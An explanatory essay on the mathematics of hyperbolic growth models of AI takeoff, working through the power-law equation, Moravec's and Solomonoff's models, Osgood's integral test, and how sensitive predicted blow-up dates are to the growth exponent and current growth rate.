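# Hyperbolic growth models of AI takeoff and how sensitive their timing is to their constants

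## What a finite-time growth model says about AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the economy or far exceeding humans. Some forecasts of its length or end date use hyperbolic growth, in which growth speeds up so much as the quantity gets larger that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity, or a blow-up. It can be calculated from a few constants, such as the present growth rate and the strength of the feedback from size to growth, but modest errors in those constants can move it by years.

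### Growth rate and doubling time

A quantity's growth rate is its increase over a period as a share of its size at the start of that period. An economy whose yearly output rises from 100 units to 103 in a year grows at 3% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If the growth rate is constant, the doubling time is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years.

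Exponential growth is the case in which the rate does hold steady. One equation covers both it and hyperbolic growth:

dx/dt = k x^(1+B)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, dx/dt is the speed at which x increases, k is a rate constant and B is the growth exponent. Dividing dx/dt by x gives the growth rate, k x^B. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the size doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes two years for both kinds of growth, and B is 1 for the hyperbolic case.

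| Multiple of starting size | Exponential: latest doubling | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: latest doubling | Hyperbolic: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 4 | 2 years | 4 | 1 year | 3 |
| 8 | 2 years | 6 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 2 years | 20 | 1.4 days | 3.996 |
| Infinite | – | never | – | 4 |

The last row follows from a geometric series, since the doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years. Each term covers half the distance left to 4, so the running total gets arbitrarily close to 4 but never passes it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before the end of the fourth year.

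Doubling times don't have to halve for growth to blow up in finite time. If the first doubling takes D years and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the time of the one before, the blow-up comes after D/(1 − q) years. That is 2D years when q is 0.5, 10D when q is 0.9, and 100D when q is 0.99. It would be hard to tell 0.9 from 0.99 using noisy data from two or three doublings, yet the time to blow-up differs by a factor of ten. In the equation above, q equals 2^(−B), so when B is small, a small error in B can also change the time to blow-up by a large factor.

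Super-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, does not always have a blow-up date. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the doubling times fall towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so the growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that modelers of AI progress have neglected this possibility, partly because the power-law equation they favor excludes it.

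Even the phrase "doubling time" becomes slippery once growth accelerates. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example in which software starts out improving at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months if the rate held, with B at 0.39. The rate does not hold, so the first doubling actually takes 3.94 months, and the blow-up comes at 16.65 months. If 4.5 months is instead the observed length of the first doubling, the blow-up comes at 19.00 months. That is a gap of more than two months, and the only thing that changed was the definition. (They offer the numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI.)

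### Why people apply the idea to AI

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

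The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described how machines could design increasingly intelligent machines. If humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any they can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows.

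Good's argument describes a loop of improvements but not how fast it runs. If each generation takes a year to build, ten years produce only ten generations, however clever the tenth is. The gains could also shrink from one generation to the next, so capability might stay below some modest level even if the improvements never end. To derive a blow-up date from the argument, a forecaster has to add an assumption about how quickly each generation follows the last.

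Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made an argument for hyperbolic growth in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a shorter version written in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers. Once the designers are AIs running on those same chips, each doubling halves the calendar time they need for the next two years' worth of work: one year, then six months, then three months. These are the hyperbolic doubling times in the table. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since designers could become faster without becoming cleverer. The argument also assumes a great deal. Ord notes that chip progress has needed more and more labor and capital to keep going, and that new factories take time to build no matter who designs the chips. Yudkowsky later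 stopped endorsing the estimate.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) combined Good's loop with the shrinking intervals. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he wrote, he saw no reason why progress would not produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the way people, who can run through "what if's" in their heads, solve many problems thousands of times faster than animals can adapt through natural selection. Vinge described the result as "an exponential runaway", though intervals that keep getting shorter imply growth faster than an exponential. Vinge gave no equation, and Anders Sandberg observes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that whether Vinge's account leads to a finite-time singularity or just to accelerating growth depends on the equation used to represent it.

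AI companies now report that parts of this loop, which was hypothetical for decades, are in operation. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The summary cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, and each better system would enlarge that workforce again. This is a concrete reason for the growth rate to rise with the level already reached.

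Such figures show that AI is entering the loop, but they do not establish B's value. Li and colleagues make this point about OpenAI's measurement of 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday, which shows how much the company uses its agents but not how much progress an extra unit of research effort produces.

### What the forecast is timing

"Takeoff in 2030" could mean that takeoff begins in 2030, that it finishes then, or that a fitted curve reaches infinity then. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among the usual mistakes. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, from accelerating change in general to literally infinite progress, and found few if any people who thought infinite progress plausible. Writers also differ over whether they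 mean one system or small group pulling ahead, or the whole economy speeding up.

When takeoff begins and how long it lasts are separate questions that depend on different evidence. Solomonoff's model, as Sandberg describes it, covers only how long takeoff lasts, counting from when machines reach roughly human problem-solving ability. If the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years, the blow-up comes after about 4.5 years at a high level of spending on AI, 11 years at a tenth of that spending, and about 21.5 years at a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes takeoff less than five times as long.

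People who accepted much the same loop have disagreed by decades about when it would start. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he found it reasonable to suppose that each further step, to AI beyond any human and then to AI far beyond, might take only years. When takeoff itself lasts four or five years, a ten-year error in the starting date affects the forecast far more than anything the growth equation contributes. The same caution applies to the Chan paper. Dong (2026), in a Chinese-language account, reports the paper's estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That period starts when AI research is fully automated, not today.

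Models fitted to history need no separate start date, because they assume that the process is already under way, so the time to blow-up is measured from the present. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and got a blow-up on 13 November 2026. Sandberg doubts that such data can support or refute an intelligence explosion, since the explosion would come from a feedback loop that was not operating when the data accumulated.

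The blow-up date is also later than the date on which any given level of capability arrives, sometimes much later. Under the power-law equation, the time to reach m times the present level is the blow-up time multiplied by 1 − m^(−B). In the example from Li and colleagues, where B is 0.39, a tenfold improvement takes 9.9 months, a hundredfold 13.9 and a thousandfold 15.5, while the blow-up comes at 16.65. The thousandfold point almost coincides with the blow-up if B is 1, but comes only about halfway there if B is 0.1. So when acceleration is weak, the blow-up may be far in the future while the capabilities people worry about arrive much sooner, and a headline date for the singularity would be a poor guide to when they arrive.

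### How to read the infinity

Using one of these models doesn't require believing in infinite capability. Sandberg points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which mark the limits of where each theory applies. He interprets a singularity in a growth model the same way, as a sign that growth will enter a different regime or factors outside the equation will take over before the predicted date. In his view, the model's plausibility depends on how well it fits past and present growth, where everything is finite. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues treat the singularity in their own equation as the point where the equation breaks down.

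Several economists have drawn the opposite lesson. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg quotes, follow Robert Solow in holding that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, so they consider any growth law that implies it implausible. They also reject laws under which knowledge starts from zero at a finite date in the past. Of the power laws in the equation above, only exact exponential growth passes both tests. Similarly, Ord quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the word "singularity", as finding it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

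Sandberg's reply is that a highly abstract model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. That seems right, and the economists' test has a further weakness: it lets exponential growth through. A civilization expanding at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, as Sandberg notes, and an exponential eventually outruns any cube. Forecasters use exponentials anyway, over stretches where they fit. (Hakenes and Irmen were writing about knowledge, where a ceiling is less obvious, so this counts for more against applying their test to output or computing power.)

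The objection still applies to anyone who doesn't specify where the curve bends. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that in finite natural systems, frictions typically slow growth well before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. Ord accepts that something will probably stop the process and asks how high the plateau is. If it is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, a hyperbola could fit only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capability. In the table, a ceiling at a million times the starting level would barely affect the first thousandfold increase, while a ceiling at three times that level would make the hyperbolic column wrong almost from the beginning.

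Some measures can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system's reliability on one kind of task reaches 100%.

### The steps in a forecast

1. Choose the quantity that grows, the event that starts the clock and the level that stops it. The scale matters already at this point. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, and therefore exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.
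2. Choose an equation, with a reason for thinking that the growth rate rises with size and goes on rising over the range in question.
3. Solve it for the time to the stated level and for the blow-up time, and work out how far each moves when each constant moves.
4. Estimate the constants. Series on population and world output are long but describe a different process, while data on AI research describe the right one and cover only a few years.
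5. Look for what the equation omits, such as ceilings, research tasks that stay slow, and the time each round of improvement takes. Ord proves that if this last quantity can never fall below some minimum, there is no blow-up, however large the gain per round.
6. Replace each constant with a range, carry the ranges through the equation, add the uncertainty about when takeoff starts, and report the spread of dates together with the probability that no blow-up happens.

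## Choosing the growth equation

Modelers usually start from the power law, dx/dt = k x^(1+B), because changing one constant, B, takes it from exponential growth to growth that blows up, meaning it reaches infinity in finite time. This convenience isn't evidence that AI research follows a power law. Other equations can fit the same data just as closely without blowing up.

### What x stands for

The quantity x can be knowledge, as in several of the economic models that Sandberg surveys, economic output, or population, as in the economist Michael Kremer's model. If x is knowledge, a B above 0 means that doubling what people know more than doubles the speed at which they learn more. Sandberg also describes an extension of Kremer's model in which research draws on both capital and earlier ideas. This model can blow up even with a fixed population if the exponents on those two inputs add up to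 more than 1, though neither input might be enough alone.

In recent models of AI, x is often software quality. Li and colleagues set out the version that Chan and colleagues use. When AI does all the research, the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality. Research output is proportional to that workforce raised to the power lambda, while a second constant, beta, sets how fast further improvements get harder to find. Combining the two gives B = lambda − beta. Ord points out that x in such a model measures efficiency, meaning how much AI labor a given stock of computing power supplies. The equation doesn't include any increase in the AI's intelligence, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI developers could also make their systems more intelligent. That is reasonable, but it means the equation doesn't model Good's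 original idea of an intelligence explosion.

Solomonoff's equation instead tracks the effective size of the computer science community, both human and machine. Spending adds machine researchers at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar, which itself grows at a rate proportional to the size of the community. These two assumptions imply that the community's growth depends on the square of its size, so B is effectively 1 once the community is large, and Solomonoff didn't have to choose it separately.

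### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to turn Vinge's argument into equations and found that a blow-up needs surprisingly little feedback. He assumed that each step in world knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = exp(W), because independent innovations compound. For example, an algorithm that halves the computation, a computer design that gets twice the work from the same gates, and a circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space together give an eightfold gain.

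Moravec chose units that removed all the constants, then varied who produces the knowledge:

- **A fixed number of people:** dW/dt = 1, so V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential progress in computing.
- **Computers alone:** dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t. Time runs up from negative values, and V becomes infinite at t = 0.
- **People and computers together:** dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). This also blows up at t = 0, but long before then it looks like the first case.

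He considered the last case the most realistic. In that case, the time left before the blow-up is ln(1 + 1/V). If computer speed doubled every two years when people did all the work, the blow-up would come about 13 years after computers contributed 1% as much as people, and two years after they contributed equally.

The computers-alone case also shows that the exponent depends on which quantity is measured. The equation for speed is dV/dt = V², a power law with B = 1, while the equation for knowledge is dW/dt = exp(W), which isn't a power law. Both quantities become infinite at the same moment. Ord explains that switching from a quantity to its logarithm can make super-exponential growth look ordinary but can't remove a blow-up, because the logarithm also goes to infinity.

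Moravec conceded that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing to search. When he tried weaker assumptions, W still became infinite in finite time with V = exp(√W) and with V = W². The latter would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge, and it gives W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Only V = W reduced growth to an exponential. The threshold between exponential growth and blow-up therefore lay somewhere between V = W and V = W², where he found the equations hard to solve.

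Four years later, Moravec (2003) solved a simpler family of equations in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. With dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) and x = 1 at t = 0, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which blows up at t = n. Here B is 1/n, so exponents of 2, 1.1 and 1.01 give blow-ups at t = 1, 10 and 100 respectively. The blow-up comes later as the exponent falls, but disappears only when the exponent reaches exactly 1, where the solution is e^t.

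### The integral test

There is a general way to tell whether an equation dx/dt = f(x) blows up. At speed f(x), a small step dx takes a time of dx/f(x). Adding up the steps from the present size, x0, to infinity gives the blow-up time:

t_s = ∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to infinity

Growth blows up only if the integral is finite, and the integral's value is the time this takes. For the power law, the integral is finite for every B above 0. The mathematician W. F. Osgood published this test in 1898. Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, apply it to the growth of cracks in materials, such as those used in aircraft wings, because that growth also follows a power law.

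The test requires f(x) to stay positive at every x from the starting value upward. Sandberg describes an equation for cities in which income rises faster than population, while upkeep rises in proportion to population. With enough resources, a large city would grow towards a blow-up, but a small enough one would spend more on upkeep than it earned and shrink.

Li and colleagues show that randomness does not necessarily change the threshold. In their model, improvements of random size arrive at random times, and a blow-up is certain if B is above 0 and impossible otherwise.

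Inputs that change over time can matter more. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend the test to dx/dt = a(t) f(x), where a(t) could represent the money or computing power available for research. Growth then blows up only if the total of a(t) over all time exceeds the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting size to infinity. If f(x) = x² and the starting size is 1, that integral is 1. If a(t) starts at 0.5 and decays as e^(−t), its total is only 0.5. In that case x levels off at twice its starting size because the inputs run out, although the same equation with constant inputs would blow up.

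A cap on inputs is weaker protection against a blow-up than a decline in inputs. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, translate limits on power, cooling and bandwidth into limits on AI improvement. Their theorem rules out a blow-up under such limits only if the remaining feedback from capability to its own growth fails the integral test. If better software speeds up its own improvement strongly enough, the equation still blows up with a capped electricity supply.

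### Just above exponential

Moravec also examined equations whose solutions grow only slightly faster than an exponential, such as dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)^p. Substituting u = 1 + ln x gives du/dt = u^p, which is a power law in u. If x starts at 1, then at p = 1, u grows exponentially and x = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that never blows up. For any p above 1, x blows up at t = 1/(p − 1). Adding another layer of logarithms repeats the pattern, with a triple exponential at the threshold and a blow-up just past it.

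Growth can also be super-exponential with p below 1. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continues, x grows roughly as exp(0.05t²), which corresponds to a p of about one half and never blows up, although the first few months look like the start of a hyperbola.

The table compares six equations, each scaled so that growth starts at 10% a year.

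| dx/dt proportional to | Years to 10 times | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 1,000,000 times | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (exponential) | 23.0 | 69.1 | 138.2 | never |
| x^1.1 | 20.6 | 49.9 | 74.9 | year 100 |
| x(1 + ln x) | 11.9 | 20.7 | 27.0 | never |
| x(1 + ln x)² | 7.0 | 8.7 | 9.3 | year 10 |
| x² | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | year 10 |
| x(1 − x/100) (logistic) | 23.7 | never | never | never |

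The double exponential never blows up, yet it reaches a thousandfold increase in less than half the time that x^1.1 takes. Near the threshold, growth that blows up and growth that doesn't would be hard to tell apart from data. With p at 1 and at 1.01, the curves stay within 17% of each other for the first 20 years, while x grows almost 600-fold. Only the curve with p at 1.01 ever blows up, and it does so in year 1,000.

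Real series show the same problem. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) fitted curves to six measures of storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a single exponential for all six. But a hyperbola, a double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break stayed close together within the data and diverged widely beyond it. The joined exponentials, which resemble economist Robin Hanson's account of growth as a series of exponential modes, scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential on four. Nagy and colleagues considered the margins too small to rank the three even with a century of data, so a few years of AI data won't be enough to separate them.

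### The argument over the exponent

Forecasters who can't choose the equation from data have to argue from the mechanism. Kurzweil did so in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, part of which Sandberg quotes. He found it "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds" that knowledge should grow at a rate proportional to its own size raised to a power above 1. He preferred a rate of n log n, which gives a double exponential. He reasoned that the total value of a network with n users grows as n log n because its value to each user grows only as log n. The internet doesn't become twice as useful to you when the number of users doubles.

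Moravec's 2003 note showed that any power above 1 produces a blow-up, as does squaring the logarithm in Kurzweil's preferred form. Moravec's earlier argument for V = W² also offers a mechanism for a higher power. Like Kurzweil, he multiplied two effects, but in his version both grew in proportion to knowledge.

Kurzweil's argument seems the weaker one to apply to research, because it concerns how useful a network is, not how fast people discover things. His premises also suggest stronger feedback. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, takes computing power to be proportional to knowledge but calls this conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Moravec used V = exp(W) for the same reason.

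In an earlier model, Kurzweil got double-exponential growth by assuming that computing resources grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asks why growing knowledge wouldn't increase those resources too, and writes that any such feedback would produce a singularity. That is true if resources grow as any positive power of knowledge, but not if they grow only as its logarithm, because knowledge x would then grow at a rate proportional to x log x, which is too slow to produce a singularity.

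Ord finds a growth rate of x log x plausible if x is the number of AI researchers and weak spillovers between researchers make each one's contribution rise with the logarithm of the total. But he thinks growth could easily fall outside this narrow range if researchers duplicate work or ideas get harder to find. His main argument for super-exponential growth without a blow-up is based on generation time instead.

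### Growth with a ceiling

Under the logistic equation, dx/dt = g x(1 − x/K), x grows almost exponentially at first, grows by the largest amount per year when it is half of K, and then levels off at K. Sandberg's rationale for applying it to knowledge is that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, which get harder to find as fewer remain. The ceiling barely shows in early data, because the relative growth rate has fallen by only 10% when x is a tenth of K.

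Growth can accelerate even when the equation includes a ceiling. In dx/dt = k x^(1+B)(1 − x/K), the growth rate rises until x reaches a fraction B/(1+B) of the ceiling K. That fraction is half when B is 1 and 28% when B is 0.39, the value in Li and colleagues' example. Until x reaches that point, a rising growth rate doesn't mean the ceiling is far away. Ord suggests a different version, f(x) − f(x)²/K, in which K is easy to mistake for the ceiling on x. If f(x) = x², growth stops when x² equals K, so a K of one million puts the ceiling at one thousand.

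### Matching the equation to the quantity

| Quantity | Form to try first | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency on fixed hardware | Power law with a ceiling | Improvements get harder to find faster than a constant beta implies |
| Effective research workforce | Power law | Slow steps that extra researchers can't shorten |
| Knowledge with weak spillovers | x(1 + ln x) | Any stronger or weaker feedback |
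| World output or population | Power law, compared with a series of exponentials | A change in what drives growth |
| Benchmark accuracy | Logistic | A harder version of the benchmark moves the ceiling |
| Time horizon | Exponential, compared with accelerating forms | The measure can become infinite when accuracy reaches 100% |

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ord notes that a system with an infinite time horizon might still lack abilities such as continual learning.

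Plotting the doubling time against the date can help choose between equations. Under a power law with B above 0, the doubling time falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up, while under a double exponential it shrinks by a constant fraction each year and never reaches zero. If the doubling time stops falling and starts to rise, the equation needs a ceiling or some other term that slows growth.

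Jafari and colleagues propose another test for runaway growth, the slope of log speed against log size. Under a power law the slope stays at 1 + B. Rescaling the losses that make up their capability measure can change the slope, even if the rescaling is strictly monotone, though they write that it can't. In Moravec's computers-alone model, the slope is always 2 for V, but for W, the logarithm of V, it equals W and keeps rising.

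A changing slope is a sign that the power law is wrong. If growth is proportional to x(1 + ln x), for example, the slope falls from 2 at the start to 1.13 by the time x has grown a thousandfold. If x initially grew 10% a year, an analyst who measured only the beginning would conclude that B is 1 and forecast a blow-up in ten years, even though x stays finite at all times.

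## Calculating the predicted time and its sensitivity to each constant

For the power law, the integral in Osgood's test gives a one-line formula for the blow-up time that depends only on the growth exponent B and the current growth rate g0. The formula also shows how much an error in either number changes the predicted time, although this depends on what the forecaster holds constant while varying that number.

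### Solving the equation

Take dx/dt = k x^(1+B), with B above 0 and x equal to x0 today. Dividing both sides by x^(1+B) and multiplying by dt puts everything involving x on the left and everything involving time on the right:

x^(−(1+B)) dx = k dt

Integration turns the left side into −x^(−B)/B and the right side into kt plus a constant. Since x is x0 when t is 0, the constant must be −x0^(−B)/B. Multiplying through by −B gives

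x^(−B) = x0^(−B) − Bkt

and raising both sides to the power −1/B gives the size at any time:

x(t) = (x0^(−B) − Bkt)^(−1/B)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks by Bk every year. Because x is a negative power of the bracket, x becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

t_s = x0^(−B)/(Bk)

A teaching page of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) separates the variables in the same way for world population, where t_s is the "Doomsday" of von Foerster's 1960 paper. Since g0 equals k x0^B, the formula shortens to

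t_s = 1/(B g0)

*Hyperbolic takeoff*, an entry in the forecasting site Metaculus' essay contest on AI progress, applies this calculation to world output. If output was growing by 0.1% a year around 1 CE, the blow-up comes 1,000/B years later, or 2,000 years if B is 0.5.

Substituting t_s into the solution gives a growth rate of g0/(1 − t/t_s) at time t. The rate has doubled when half the time to t_s has passed, and is ten times its starting value when 90% has passed. The time left is always 1/(B g), where g is the current growth rate. A forecaster who predicts a blow-up in ten years can therefore check the prediction after five, when growth should be twice as fast. If growth is no faster, the formula again gives ten years, so the predicted date is now five years later.

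The doubling times follow from the same solution. Going from x to 2x takes

(1 − 2^(−B)) x^(−B)/(Bk)

The next doubling starts from 2x, which multiplies this expression by 2^(−B), so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. That fraction is 71% if B is 0.5 and 93% if B is 0.1.

### Elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. For small changes it equals the slope of the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of the input. Here

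ln t_s = −ln B − ln g0

so the elasticity is −1 for B and −1 for g0. Raising either by 1% brings the blow-up about 1% closer.

For large errors it is safer to use the formula itself, because the effect isn't symmetric. Halving B lengthens the blow-up time by 100%, while doubling B shortens it by only 50%. If B and g0 could each be 20% too high or too low, the blow-up time could be anywhere from 69% to 156% of the central figure. In the example from Li and colleagues, the central figure is 16.65 months, so the range is 11.6 to 26 months.

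The same percentage error also shifts the predicted date by more when the blow-up is further away. If output in 1 CE had been growing by 0.11% a year instead of 0.1%, the blow-up would have come 182 years sooner. The same 10% rise in g0 brings forward a blow-up 16.65 months away by only a month and a half.

Although the elasticities are equal, B usually adds more error to the predicted time. A forecaster can estimate g0 from how fast x is growing now, but estimating B requires a longer or cleaner record, because B depends on how that rate changes as x grows. The elasticities also apply to percentage errors, so the same absolute error matters more when B is small. An error of 0.05 is 5% if B is 1 and 50% if B is 0.1. In recent models of AI research, B is the difference between two estimated constants, lambda and beta, so modest errors in those can become a large percentage error in B.

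### What stays fixed

Those elasticities of −1 assume that the forecaster holds today's known growth rate fixed while varying B. Holding k fixed instead can reverse the effect of raising B. If x0 is 1, raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the blow-up time from 2 to 1.67, in units of 1/k. If x0 is 0.001, the same change lengthens it from about 63 to 105.

This is because k is the growth rate x would have at a size of exactly 1, in whatever units the forecaster has chosen. If x is a thousandth of that size today, it grows at only k × 0.001^B, which is 0.032k if B is 0.5 and 0.016k if B is 0.6. Raising B from 0.5 to 0.6 while keeping k fixed therefore halves today's growth rate, and the stronger acceleration doesn't make up for the slower start.

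The Metaculus essay points out that B has no units, while the rate constant k depends on the unit of time. If history ran a thousand times faster, k would be a thousand times larger and B would be the same. But k also depends on the unit of size. Switching from billions of dollars to trillions multiplies k by 1,000^B, which is about 32 if B is 0.5 and 63 if B is 0.6. It therefore makes no sense to combine k from one study with a different exponent from another source.

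Many forecasts measure a growth rate at one size and apply it at another. Suppose the growth rate was g1 when the size was x1, and takeoff starts at size x0. Then k is g1 x1^(−B), and

t_s = (x1/x0)^B/(B g1)

This covers the earlier cases too, since keeping k amounts to setting x1 to 1. The table gives the elasticities.

| What stays fixed | Blow-up time | Elasticity to B | Elasticity to the rate | Elasticity to x0 |
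|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth rate, g0 | 1/(B g0) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rate constant, k | x0^(−B)/(Bk) | −(1 + B ln x0) | −1 | −B |
| Growth rate g1 at size x1 | (x1/x0)^B/(B g1) | −(1 + B ln(x0/x1)) | −1 | −B |

B matters more the further a forecaster extrapolates upward from x1 to x0, because B determines how much growth has sped up by the time takeoff starts.

The Metaculus essay's forecast, for example, measures AI's output as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Using figures for 2021 and 2022, it estimates that AI revenue was rising by about 0.01% of gross world product a year on investment of about 0.1%. With B at 0.5, this makes k about 3. It then supposes that AI able to replace human effort arrives and that all of gross world product goes into improving it, so x0 is 1. In the model, world output then doubles for the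 first time after about 70 days, and the blow-up comes after eight months.

Here x0 is a thousand times x1, so the elasticity to B is about −4.5. With B at 0.4, the same data give a k of 1.6 and a blow-up 19 months away, while a B of 0.6 gives a k of 6.3 and a blow-up in three months. These values of B are only one standard deviation either side of the essay's estimate. The essay's uncertainty analysis draws B and k independently, which leaves out the link between them.

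The assumption about x0 matters less. The essay acknowledges that the world couldn't devote much more than 10% to 20% of its output to AI, because trying to would drive up input prices. Starting from x0 = 0.1 lengthens the predicted time from eight months to 25, so a tenfold change in x0 changes the time by a factor of about three. In this model, takeoff is also faster the later it begins if k stays the same, because the economy paying for it will be larger.

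### Time to a finite level

The earlier formula for the time to a given multiple of the present size also follows from the solution. Putting M x0 in place of x in the equation for x^(−B) gives

t_M = (1 − M^(−B))/(B g0)

As B approaches 0, the predicted time approaches (ln M)/g0, the result for ordinary exponential growth. The table uses a current growth rate equivalent to doubling every 12 months, so g0 is 0.058 per month. All times are in months.

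| B | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 24 | 34 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 30 | 57 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 11.6 | 36 | 86 | 173 |
| 0 | 12.0 | 40 | 120 | never |

Lowering B from 1 to 0.1 makes the blow-up time ten times as long. The time x takes to grow a thousandfold becomes five times as long, and the time it takes to grow tenfold becomes a little more than twice as long. More than half of the extra time before the blow-up comes after x has grown a thousandfold.

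The elasticity of t_M to g0 is always −1, but its elasticity to B moves closer to zero as B falls. For a thousandfold rise, the elasticity to B is −0.99 if B is 1, −0.63 if B is 0.25 and −0.31 if B is 0.1. When B is 0.1, raising it by 10% brings the blow-up forward by 16 months but the thousandfold rise by less than three months. Raising g0 by 10% instead would bring the thousandfold rise forward by eight months. A forecaster interested in a thousandfold rise who suspects that acceleration is weak should therefore put more effort into measuring current growth than into refining B.

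Predicting the time to a finite level also avoids the problem at B = 0, where the blow-up time becomes infinite. The time to a thousandfold rise changes smoothly as B passes through zero. It is 86 months if B is 0.1, 120 if B is 0, and 172 if B is −0.1, in which case the proportional growth rate falls as x increases. A forecaster who can't tell whether B is slightly above or below zero can still give a usable range for the thousandfold rise, but can't give a latest date for the blow-up.

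The time to reach a given speed of growth, by contrast, is as sensitive to B as the blow-up time is. Growth becomes n times as fast as today at t_s(1 − 1/n), so a tenfold speed-up comes 90% of the way to the blow-up, whatever B is. Chan and colleagues estimate a time of this kind when they say that AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. In Li and colleagues' reconstruction of that estimate, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, and nine doublings take 17.3 months. The full series of doublings would take 19.0 months. If B were half as large and the first doubling still took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take 25 months, but the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months.

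### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations, and his date is much less sensitive to spending than t_s is to g0. The equations are

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and machine, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1 and computing gets no cheaper, a year's spending buys machines equivalent to the whole human community. A determines how fast the community improves computing. With x initially doubling every four years, A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

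The second equation says that dx/dt = A c x. Since R x is dc/dt, this is the same as dx/dt = (A/R) c dc/dt, which integrates to x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting that into the first equation leaves an equation in c alone:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The time for c to reach infinity is the integral of dc/(R + A(c² − 1)/2) from c = 1 to infinity. It gives slightly shorter times than those Solomonoff published. All times below are in years.

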